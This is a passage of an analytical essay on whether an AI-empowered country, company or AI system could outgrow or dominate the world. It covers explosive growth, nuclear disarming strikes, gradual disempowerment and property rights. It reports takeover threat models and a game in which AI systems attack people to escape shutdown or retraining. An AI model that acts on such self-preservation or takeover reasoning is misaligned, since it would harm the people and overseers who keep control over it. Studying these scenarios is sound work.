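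Shutting others out of space might be expropriation, depending partly on whether its resources belong to everybody or to nobody. Even if they belong to nobody, a claim might be unfair if it left too little for others. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought people could make unowned land their own by working it, at least where enough land of the same quality was left for everyone else. A claim to 90% of the solar system's sunlight would leave others far more energy than the Earth receives, but it would also leave them permanently weaker than the claimant.

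Using resources is different in practice from keeping others away from them. A country could build solar collectors around the Sun without threatening anyone. To reserve the sunlight it was not yet using, it would have to stop other countries' launches or disable their equipment. It would then be relying on more than growth and taking away an opportunity that others had been ready to use.

### One company against the world

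Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Once AI did far more mental labour than people, this monopoly would give the company almost all of the world's mental labour. But it would still have few factories, machines or robots, and before a rival caught up in AI, it would have to build more of them than the rest of the world owned.

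Buying them would be hopeless. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital, meaning its buildings, machines and equipment, at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year would barely make a difference. He instead imagines that it acquires $1 trillion of capital that can make more of itself, such as robots and the factories that build them, and then has nine months before its monopoly ends. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach 2⁹ = 512 trillion dollars and pass the rest of the world. Slower doubling would leave the company far short:

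| Time for the capital to double | Capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion |

Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double, rather than a month, soon after AI could do all the work people do (the bottom row of the table). In a later note, he wrote that this estimate was for the wrong moment, because by the end of a software intelligence explosion the company would be using AI that was much better at designing robots and factories. He now finds fast enough doubling more plausible, although the post still calls the whole scenario unlikely.

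The company could also start more slowly. If each doubling took a fifth less time than the one before, the first could take two months and the company would still finish all nine within nine months. Slower growth would also be enough if the monopoly lasted longer. With a doubling time of a year, the company would need a monopoly of almost nine years, assuming that the rest of the world's capital did not grow.

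A company would have one advantage over a country, because its managers could refuse any sale that helped others catch up, whereas a government would have to stop thousands of separate firms from making such sales. But the company would need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base larger than the country's own.

### Would growth accelerate at all?

Everything so far assumes that AI can make economies grow much faster than they do now, which most economists doubt. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, a little above official projections.

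The economists also considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, their median forecast for annual growth by 2050 was only 3.5%. They gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If the United States grew at 3.5% and everyone else at 2.5%, its share of world output would take about 113 years to rise from a quarter to a half, which would give other countries plenty of time to copy it.

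Forecasters in the survey disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better AI systems will not settle the dispute by themselves. The dispute is mainly about how much the work that still requires humans would slow the rest of the economy.

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's earlier report from June 2021, the innovation economist Benjamin Jones argues that bottlenecks would limit growth and calls a rate of 30% a year very unlikely. As people get better at making something, its price falls, and they spend more of their money on things that are still hard to make. A farmer in Illinois once harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Computers have improved enormously without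 speeding up overall growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

Research has bottlenecks too. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait years for somebody to build one. Jones also wrote that machine learning was far from taking over general mental work. That claim looks much weaker now, but his point about experiments and physical limits does not depend on it.

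Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much the bottlenecks would limit growth. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. Their answers depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily plentiful work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another. If people keep doing the other half of the tasks exactly as before, output is multiplied by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Davidson used σ = 2/3, which gives 4. With σ = 1/2 output only doubles, and Jones's answer corresponds to a σ of about 0.37.

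The difference matters for whether a country could pass half of world output. If only the United States gained from AI, a fourfold rise in its output would take its share from 25% to 57%, while a 50% rise would take it to only 33%. On Davidson's figure, a single burst of growth might therefore be enough, even if bottlenecks then stopped further growth.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of research is the basis for many estimates of software progress, shares the concern about bottlenecks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti call them "weak links". In their model, automation still speeds up growth because it produces ideas that lead to more automation. But if AI continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last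 weak links. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its simulations are speculative.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different date. In their model, progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, in which output heads towards infinity. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti expect it to spread slowly even when it is speeding up, and there is no automated economy yet in which to test the two views.

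A holder could outgrow the rest of the world even if its explosive growth were temporary. Benjamin Jones allowed that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained 30% growth. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 30% a year while everyone else grew at 3%, it would produce more than half of world output in less than five years and 77% in ten. The leader's share depends as much on the followers' growth as on its own. If the followers copied enough to grow at 20%, the leader would have only 43% after ten years.

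Jones also expected pilots, doctors, lawyers and the owners of old equipment to try to block technology that made their skills or property worthless. Davidson agreed that this could cause long delays, but replied that if just one region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, the others would have to follow or let it dominate world output. Resistance in other countries could therefore help a holder by delaying their automation, though resistance at home would delay its own.

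## Could a research lead defeat armed resistance, including nuclear weapons?

Davidson's account of one country outgrowing the rest leaves out force. Countries that saw their share of the world shrinking might fight, and some of them have nuclear weapons. To rule the nuclear-armed countries, a holder would have to disarm them or make them submit while they could still destroy its cities.

Greater wealth alone would not be enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, political scientist James Fearon writes in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities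 without first defeating its army. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still have little power to coerce it. That advantage is far greater than the one in the earlier example of two diverging economies, where the larger finished about fifty times the size of the smaller.

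### How many warheads would get through?

A state has a second-strike capability if it can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. A holder could try to remove this capability by destroying the weapons before launch, cutting leaders off from their forces, or intercepting missiles in flight. It could combine these methods, but together they would have to work almost perfectly.

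If a rival launched 200 warheads and the holder stopped 95% of them, ten would still arrive. The table shows how much higher the interception rate would have to be for a good chance that none arrive.

| Share of 200 warheads stopped | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The last column treats each warhead's chance of getting through as independent, but real failures would come in groups. If ten submarines carried 20 warheads each, and the holder had a 95% chance of sinking each submarine in time, an average of ten warheads would still arrive, but the holder would have a 60% chance of facing none and a 40% chance of facing at least 20. According to Winter-Levy, one real submarine could carry as many as 200.

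Missile defence would make the task easier. If an attack destroyed 95% of the 200 warheads and interceptors stopped 90% of the remaining ten, one would get through on average. The rival could partly offset this by building more weapons, since doubling its arsenal would double the number that got through.

Whether ten warheads are too many is a political question. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear specialists. Most academics think even 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do so much damage that "winning" would mean little. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A holder that cared little about its own people might accept more losses than an elected government would. But the rival would choose the targets, and ten warheads could destroy the data centres and chip factories that the holder's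 lead depended on.

### The case that AI could do it

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage even over nuclear powers. According to LawAI, a research group on AI and law, he expects AI to find an adversary's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Amadori and colleagues also quote his suggestion that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. LawAI points out that a country left as the only nuclear power could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world, but is unsure that AI could bring this about.

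*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares the only nation with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, an example that readers of Bostrom's book had already disputed. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper, concedes that such a nation would probably have to overcome mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The post calls this "a high bar" but lists several technologies that might make it possible.

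History offers some support for the worry about speed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States having working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines in service. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could spread out their weapons. In reality, technology advanced slowly enough that rivals had time to protect their forces. The post raises the concern that automated military research would not leave them that time.

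Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. A holder would need satellites and underwater drones to track mobile launchers and submarines, accurate missiles to destroy weapons on land, and perhaps tens of thousands of interceptors in space. Pimpale expects AI to automate most of the design and office work behind such projects. He argues that by the mid-2030s this could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the country with the best AI, while its rivals' costs stayed the same. He also thinks that accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

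Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends. If a rival can build a missile for $1 million and the holder needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, the holder will lose a spending contest. Pimpale then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, so that the holder wins easily. But that is a hundredfold fall, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

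Even the tenfold figure is uncertain. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration and sales. The remaining 31–51% goes to producing what they sell. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale thinks savings on expensive components could make this possible. One navigation device for satellites sells for more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

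He also assumes that the rival gets no benefit from AI. If AI made the rival's missiles ten times cheaper too, the holder would again have to spend $10 for every $1 the rival spent. A rival four months behind, as open models recently were, could probably get much of the same saving before the holder had built anything on this scale. The holder would have to keep its best AI from the rival for years.

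### Cheap ways to stay dangerous

A threatened state would respond, and Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, stress that it could often do so without advanced technology. It could cover roads with netting, move its launchers more often, or build decoy launchers. Submarines are even harder to find, because the ocean is enormous and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The state could also play recordings of submarines to confuse a search, or behave misleadingly in missile tests so that AI systems trained on the results would draw the wrong conclusions.

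Decoys also affect the cost-exchange ratio. Suppose AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, but the holder had to fire one at every object that might be a warhead. A $1 million missile that released nine convincing decoys would then require ten interceptors, which would also cost $1 million. If the decoys were cheap, the holder would lose its cost advantage. AI that could reliably distinguish warheads from decoys would restore that advantage, but the rival has a strong incentive to prevent the holder from collecting the data needed to train such a system.

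Fearon adds that a perfect missile shield would only encourage rivals to deliver bombs in other ways. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Cutting leaders off from their forces might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to fire if the country has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

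Fearon's deeper objection is that the holder could not know beforehand whether its attack would work. It could test a sensor or an interceptor, but it could not rehearse a surprise attack on all of a real adversary's weapons at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time. The holder could allow for failures it knew about, for instance by aiming two missiles at each target, but this would not help against a submarine it had never detected. AI could improve its simulations, but they would still depend on guesses about secret forces and how their crews would behave.

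Some limits would apply to any AI, however capable. Fearon notes that if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the plan before the order goes out. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data well enough for a perfect first strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is less sure of that. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI learns to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers mind control on that scale fanciful.

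These countermeasures have their own dangers. Launchers that move faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if nobody could carry one out. An attempt at domination could therefore cause a nuclear war without producing a singleton.

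### Fast research and slow construction

A new design cannot threaten a submarine until somebody has built, tested and deployed it. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends largely on how fast a holder turns AI progress into a military advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. If the holder is faster, its rivals may be vulnerable for a while.

For example, suppose a holder needs three years to build the necessary satellites and interceptors. Its rival notices after six months and then needs two years to spread out its forces and add decoys, so the rival finishes six months before the holder. But if AI and robots let the holder build everything in one year, and the rival still notices after six months and needs two years to respond, the holder has a year and a half to attack before the rival is ready.

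Researchers at OpenAI take this possibility seriously. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned new submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. The scenario is not a forecast, and it describes the state of knowledge rather than the number of working sensors in the sea.

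In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) show how slowly states now adapt. Builders began the first of those submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. However, they think a country that kept inventing different ways to retaliate could probably always inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker. The United States has already developed several that it chose not to deploy. They warn that continually inventing new ones could start a destabilising arms race.

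The holder would also face slow institutions. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Military experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues often said that the main obstacle was getting armed forces to use AI, more than the technology itself. These delays would shrink if robots built the factories and AI systems ran the forces. Whether the holder could outpace its rivals therefore depends partly on how quickly its industry could double. That speed is uncertain, and it also determines whether a company could outbuild the rest of the world.

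Large projects would also alert the rival, because nobody could hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A holder might have more success with AI that found new clues in satellite images and intercepted messages the holder had already collected. Winter-Levy acknowledges that other states might not notice such a breakthrough, which would require little construction. This is probably the most worrying case for the rival, although the holder would still have to trust an analysis it could not check.

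The Cold War provides some evidence on whether leaders would act on such an advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy at times tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough for a disarming strike. In the late 1940s, the United States had the only atomic bombs and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union, which Winter-Levy attributes to ethical and political restraint. This is reassuring about elected American governments, but there is less reason to expect the same restraint from a holder already trying to rule the world.

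### Getting its way without disarming anyone

A holder could dominate much of the world while leaving the nuclear powers alone, because most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon expects that the first country to use advanced AI in battle will find it easier to take territory from these countries, just as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, since attackers have to cross open ground under accurate fire. A defender without comparable AI would have less of this advantage.

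Nuclear-armed allies might protect some of these countries, but only if the holder believed those allies would risk their own cities to do so. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more has an advantage, and an ally usually cares less than the country under threat.

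A holder that subdued every state lacking nuclear weapons would not be a singleton, because nuclear-armed states could still threaten its supremacy. But the people it ruled would lose their property and political say just as they would under a singleton.

The holder could also press a nuclear rival on matters that were not worth a nuclear war. A government would probably risk one to prevent an invasion. It might not over an export ban, a contested satellite or a claim to some asteroids, even if a long series of such losses would eventually leave it powerless. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a country less against being outgrown than against being conquered. The rival might eventually decide that its survival was at stake and refuse to concede more, but neither side could be sure when that would happen.

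Cyberattacks would let the holder do serious harm without sending troops. Fearon worries that if the holder could find every weakness in its own systems while shutting down an enemy's communications, its conventional forces might become much stronger for a time. If both sides had penetrated each other's systems, neither could trust its own weapons, and both might become more cautious. Winter-Levy says that cyberattacks, economic sanctions and propaganda have, at best, a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed states. AI might make all three more effective, but a state facing ruin could still threaten nuclear retaliation.

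Propaganda might work best by weakening resistance. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, but he expects it to make people more divided and less willing to trust one another. A divided country might fail to agree on the countermeasures it needed, even though the propaganda would not make its people obey the holder.

Even an unbeatable weapon might not bring political control. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that powerful states would still face limits in turning military strength into the results they want. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. But a holder with automated soldiers would have less need to worry about its own casualties, and it might not want to govern anyone. It could leave a country to run itself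 and destroy any laboratory or weapons factory that might threaten it.

### What the disagreement depends on

Pimpale and his critics agree that a small advance in finding or intercepting weapons would not be enough. In an earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defined success as disarming all other states without suffering unacceptable damage in return. That definition does not specify how much damage is acceptable. A holder unwilling to accept any damage would need something close to the bottom row of the table, while one willing to lose several cities could act with a much less complete advantage.

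The critics' case is strongest if the rival has time to respond. A lead of a few months would probably not be enough, because building the necessary equipment takes longer than that and rivals could protect themselves fairly cheaply. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very rapid advance in AI, which Lalwani says "could really change the calculus", though both think political and technical obstacles would remain.

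Fearon goes further, arguing that superintelligence, whenever it arrived, would be unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. His argument assumes the holder could not confirm that it had found every weapon. Better AI might reduce that uncertainty, but a rival could use AI to increase it, and nobody has shown which side would benefit more. For a disarming attack to make sense, the holder would need a large lead in AI, factories fast enough to exploit that lead before others caught up, and either good evidence that the attack would work or a willingness to risk its own cities.

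## Why would the holder take from others instead of trading with them?

A holder strong enough to defeat every rival might still do better by trading with them. Taking is worthwhile only if what the holder seizes is worth more than the total of the resources used to seize it, the cooperation lost afterwards and the expected punishment. The lost cooperation is the work and goods that people would have kept supplying if left alone. The expected punishment is the harm others might do in return, multiplied by the chance that they do it.

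Suppose a holder could seize foreign factories worth 100. The soldiers would cost 40, and the engineers who run the factories would leave, which would cost another 50. A 10% chance of retaliation that would do 300 worth of damage adds an expected cost of 30. The total is 120, so the holder would lose 20 by taking the factories. Now suppose that robots can occupy and run the factories, and that better defences cut the chance of retaliation to about 3%. Occupying the factories then costs 5, replacing the engineers costs 5, and the expected damage from retaliation is about 10, so the holder would gain about 80.

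These numbers are invented, but in this example the holder could gain by taking from others before it had automated everything. Cheaper soldiers alone would turn the loss of 20 into a gain of 15, and replacing the engineers alone would turn it into a gain of 25. Better defences alone would let the holder break even.

Threats could save the holder most of the resources an invasion would require, because owners who expect to lose everything might hand over half without a fight. Taking property can also be worth more to the holder than the property's market price. A laboratory that makes no money may be worth seizing if it could one day produce a rival.

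### When the holder no longer needs people

Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series published online in 2025, argues that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools and roads and runs courts that protect property. If AI did the work, the state could tax AI companies instead and would get no return from educating anyone.

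The essays compare this to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other governments came to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, that would be a sign, according to the essays, that the curse had begun.

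But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essays quote, think rulers like Oman's provide welfare when they fear a revolt. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

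The governments of Oman and Norway did not depend on their citizens' labour for most of their money, but citizens could still threaten or remove their rulers. The essays argue that AI would weaken this protection too, because surveillance could find plotters and drones could defeat an uprising. Votes might protect people for longer, but only if whoever commanded the drones accepted election results.

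The comparison with oil is weaker if many companies sell equally good AI, because competition would push prices down and leave little profit to live on. A holder that kept its AI from everyone else would avoid this problem. *The Intelligence Curse* says that locking down AI laboratories and centralising the technology is the most likely way to trigger the curse.

Automation would also make generosity cheaper for the holder. If world output grew a hundredfold, giving everyone today's average income would take only 1% of it. But people would depend on this gift, and if the holder stopped giving, they would have nothing to withhold in return.

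### Losing power without a plot

People could lose this leverage without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments through many separate decisions to use AI, without any person or AI system plotting to seize power.

The process could begin when a firm replaces its staff with cheaper AI. Its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. Wages, which have been about 60% of American output for more than a century, then shrink as a share of the economy. Firms produce less for ordinary households and more for one another. AI companies spend some of their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to refuse them. In the past, states expanded schooling and political rights partly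 because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. Every sale could be voluntary, so it would be hard to call the loss of property expropriation, although people would also have lost their political say without agreeing to it.

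Nobody would be in charge of a world like this, so it would not be a singleton. But it would make taking from others easier for anyone who tried later. The engineers who might have gone on strike would have lost their jobs years before, and the government would need the holder's taxes more than the voters' approval. A company founder who would never have considered robbing the public at the start could find ten years later that nothing prevented it.

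The argument assumes that AI will become better and cheaper than people at nearly every job, but does not establish how quickly. If it took decades, voters could pass laws to share the profits while their work still mattered. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic pressure would weaken the political response, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Fear of being next

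People without wages could still live on shares, pensions and rent, as long as others respected their property. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that powerful owners would have a selfish reason to respect it. If they robbed one group, every other owner would worry about being next. People would stop investing, and there would be less to buy with the stolen money.

Guive gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war against Alaska. Guive thinks they hold back mainly because robbing Alaska would destroy trust in property everywhere. But Americans also have family there, and many would think robbing it wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint comes from fear of destroying that trust. He also points to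 Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, though Russia was also fighting a civil war.

Tom Davidson uses the example of 51 people who exclude the other 49. If they succeed, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and then 14 of the 26 can exclude the other 12. Suppose each of the hundred people starts with 1 unit of wealth and each seizure destroys a fifth of what remains. After the first seizure, each of the 51 has about 1.6 units. After the fourth, only eight people own anything. If nobody could predict who those eight would be, each of the original 51 could expect to end up with about 0.8 units on average, less than they had at the start.

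However, the 51 gain if they can stop after the first seizure. They might manage this if an obvious distinction, such as nationality, separated them from their victims. Guive considers the distinction between AI systems and people. He thinks AI systems would be more likely to unite against people if they were denied any rights. He expects the distinction to become less clear if many kinds of AI gradually join mixed organisations with people.

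The risk of setting a precedent for seizure would not restrain a holder with no rivals or internal factions. Guive accepts that an agent able to seize everything by itself would have no reason to preserve others' trust in property, because it would not need their investment and no one left could use the precedent against it. His optimism therefore depends on power staying divided. He thinks it probably will, and gives a software intelligence explosion only a 5–10% chance.

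Most holders would have factions, at least at first. A president who wanted to seize foreign property would need generals and ministers, and a company founder would need directors and senior staff. Each of them might fear being excluded next. That fear would protect outsiders only until AI systems replaced these people.

### What is left to gain

A very rich holder would have little to gain by taking more. If it already owned 99% of the world's wealth, seizing the rest would make it only about 1% richer. Even a slight concern for other people, or a slight dislike of violence, could be enough to stop it.

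This argument applies better to a holder with no rivals than the precedent argument does, because it does not require anyone to be able to hit back. But taking would also use very few resources. A holder that felt nothing for its victims would still come out ahead by taking something worth 1 to it if doing so used resources worth 0.2. Some goals also have no natural limit, so a holder that wanted as much computing power as possible would value the last 1% as highly per unit as the first. Whether an AI system would have such a goal is a separate question.

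The holder might also take others' property to prevent rivals from emerging. A few chip factories could be a small part of the world's wealth and still allow someone to build a rival AI system. A holder confident that nobody could ever challenge it would have less reason to seize them. Everyone else may therefore be in the most danger while the holder is strong enough to take their property but still afraid of being overtaken.

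### A game between people and AI systems

Fear can lead to an attack even when both sides would prefer peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models this as a game between people and AI systems with different goals. Each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For people, attacking includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it to have different goals. For AI systems, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing human goals. The numbers are illustrative payoffs, and higher is better.

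| | AI systems ignore people | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore AI systems | 3,000 each | People 0, AI systems 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI systems 0 | 1,000 each |

If the AI systems ignore people, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If the AI systems attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. People do better by attacking in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the AI systems. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

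A peace treaty would not keep the two sides from fighting, because no court would be able to punish a side that broke it and won. Threatening AI systems with punishment would not deter them either if they already expected people to delete them.

Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted while people continue to make them work. In their example, an obedient AI system then gets 1,500 instead of the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500 instead of the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI systems more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000. The AI systems might also expect people to withdraw the right later.

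Their preferred solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking.

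That total counts a trade in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later trades generally just means that more trades are needed. But if each trade counted for 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 5,000. That rate allows heavy discounting, about 20% a year, if trades are daily, but almost none if there is only one trade a year. The discount also has to cover the chance that trade will stop, perhaps because one side no longer needs what the other sells.

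Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein describe this situation as a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if both sides do it but disastrous for a side that does it alone. If the payoff from peaceful trade is 6,000, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If the payoff is 5,001, that chance has to be below about 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

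Their argument applies to AI systems of moderate power, meaning a broad range around human ability. People can switch off a weaker system. A much stronger one could overpower people at little risk and might not need anything from them. When power is this unequal, fear of a damaging fight no longer restrains the stronger side, so peace depends on how much that side gains from trade.

Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could stay valuable for a long time, even if AI were better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its computers and save the chips for harder work. But if it were short of energy, it might seize the power supply that people need to live instead of trading with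 them.

This shows that an AI system could gain by hiring people, but not that it would gain more by hiring them than by taking their land and power stations. Guive's argument avoids this problem, because fear of a precedent could protect even people whose labour was worth nothing. However, it works only if there are several powerful owners, while Salib and Goldstein's works only if the weaker side has something worth buying.

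The same game can describe a human holder facing everyone else. People already have the right to make contracts, so granting it would change nothing between the two sides. The outcome depends on whether the holder still wants what other people sell and whether the courts are independent of the holder. A singleton would control the courts, so nobody could enforce a contract against it.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. But in these cases, neither group could do all of the other's work.

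### Conquerors who still needed workers

The Spanish conquest of the Americas is a better test of how a stronger group treats people whose work it wants. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Their steel, guns and horses gave them an advantage in battle, but not enough to win the war. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. The Spanish recovered in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs, and returned the next year with tens of thousands of local allies. By then smallpox had killed many of the city's defenders.

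The allies made the conquest much easier for the Spanish. After the war, the Spanish took gold and political control but left most farmers on the land, because they wanted to live off the farmers' work. Under the *encomienda* system, the Crown gave colonists the right to demand labour and tribute from particular communities. The conquerors thus used force to get most of the cooperation they needed. Epidemics and harsh treatment then killed so many people that the colonists ran short of workers.

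Punishment was weak as well. When the Crown tried to limit the *encomienda* in 1542, colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the king's viceroy. Promises between the two sides had been unreliable from the start. The Inca ruler Atahualpa filled a room with gold to buy his freedom from Francisco Pizarro, who accepted the gold and had him executed.

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, had a smaller technological lead in Bengal. Indian rulers also had cannon and muskets, and some hired European officers to train their troops. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 Company soldiers defeated an army of perhaps 50,000, largely because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back his men. Bengali bankers supported the plot. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler of Bengal, then removed him three years later when he could not meet its demands for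 money.

Before it conquered Bengal, the East India Company had bought Bengali cloth largely with silver from abroad. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it began buying the cloth with that money. Bengalis were now paying for their own exports, though the purchases still looked like trade. The Company went on collecting taxes through the famine of 1769–70, which killed millions, though historians dispute how many. By 1772 the Company needed a loan from the British government, and Parliament began to supervise it in 1773.

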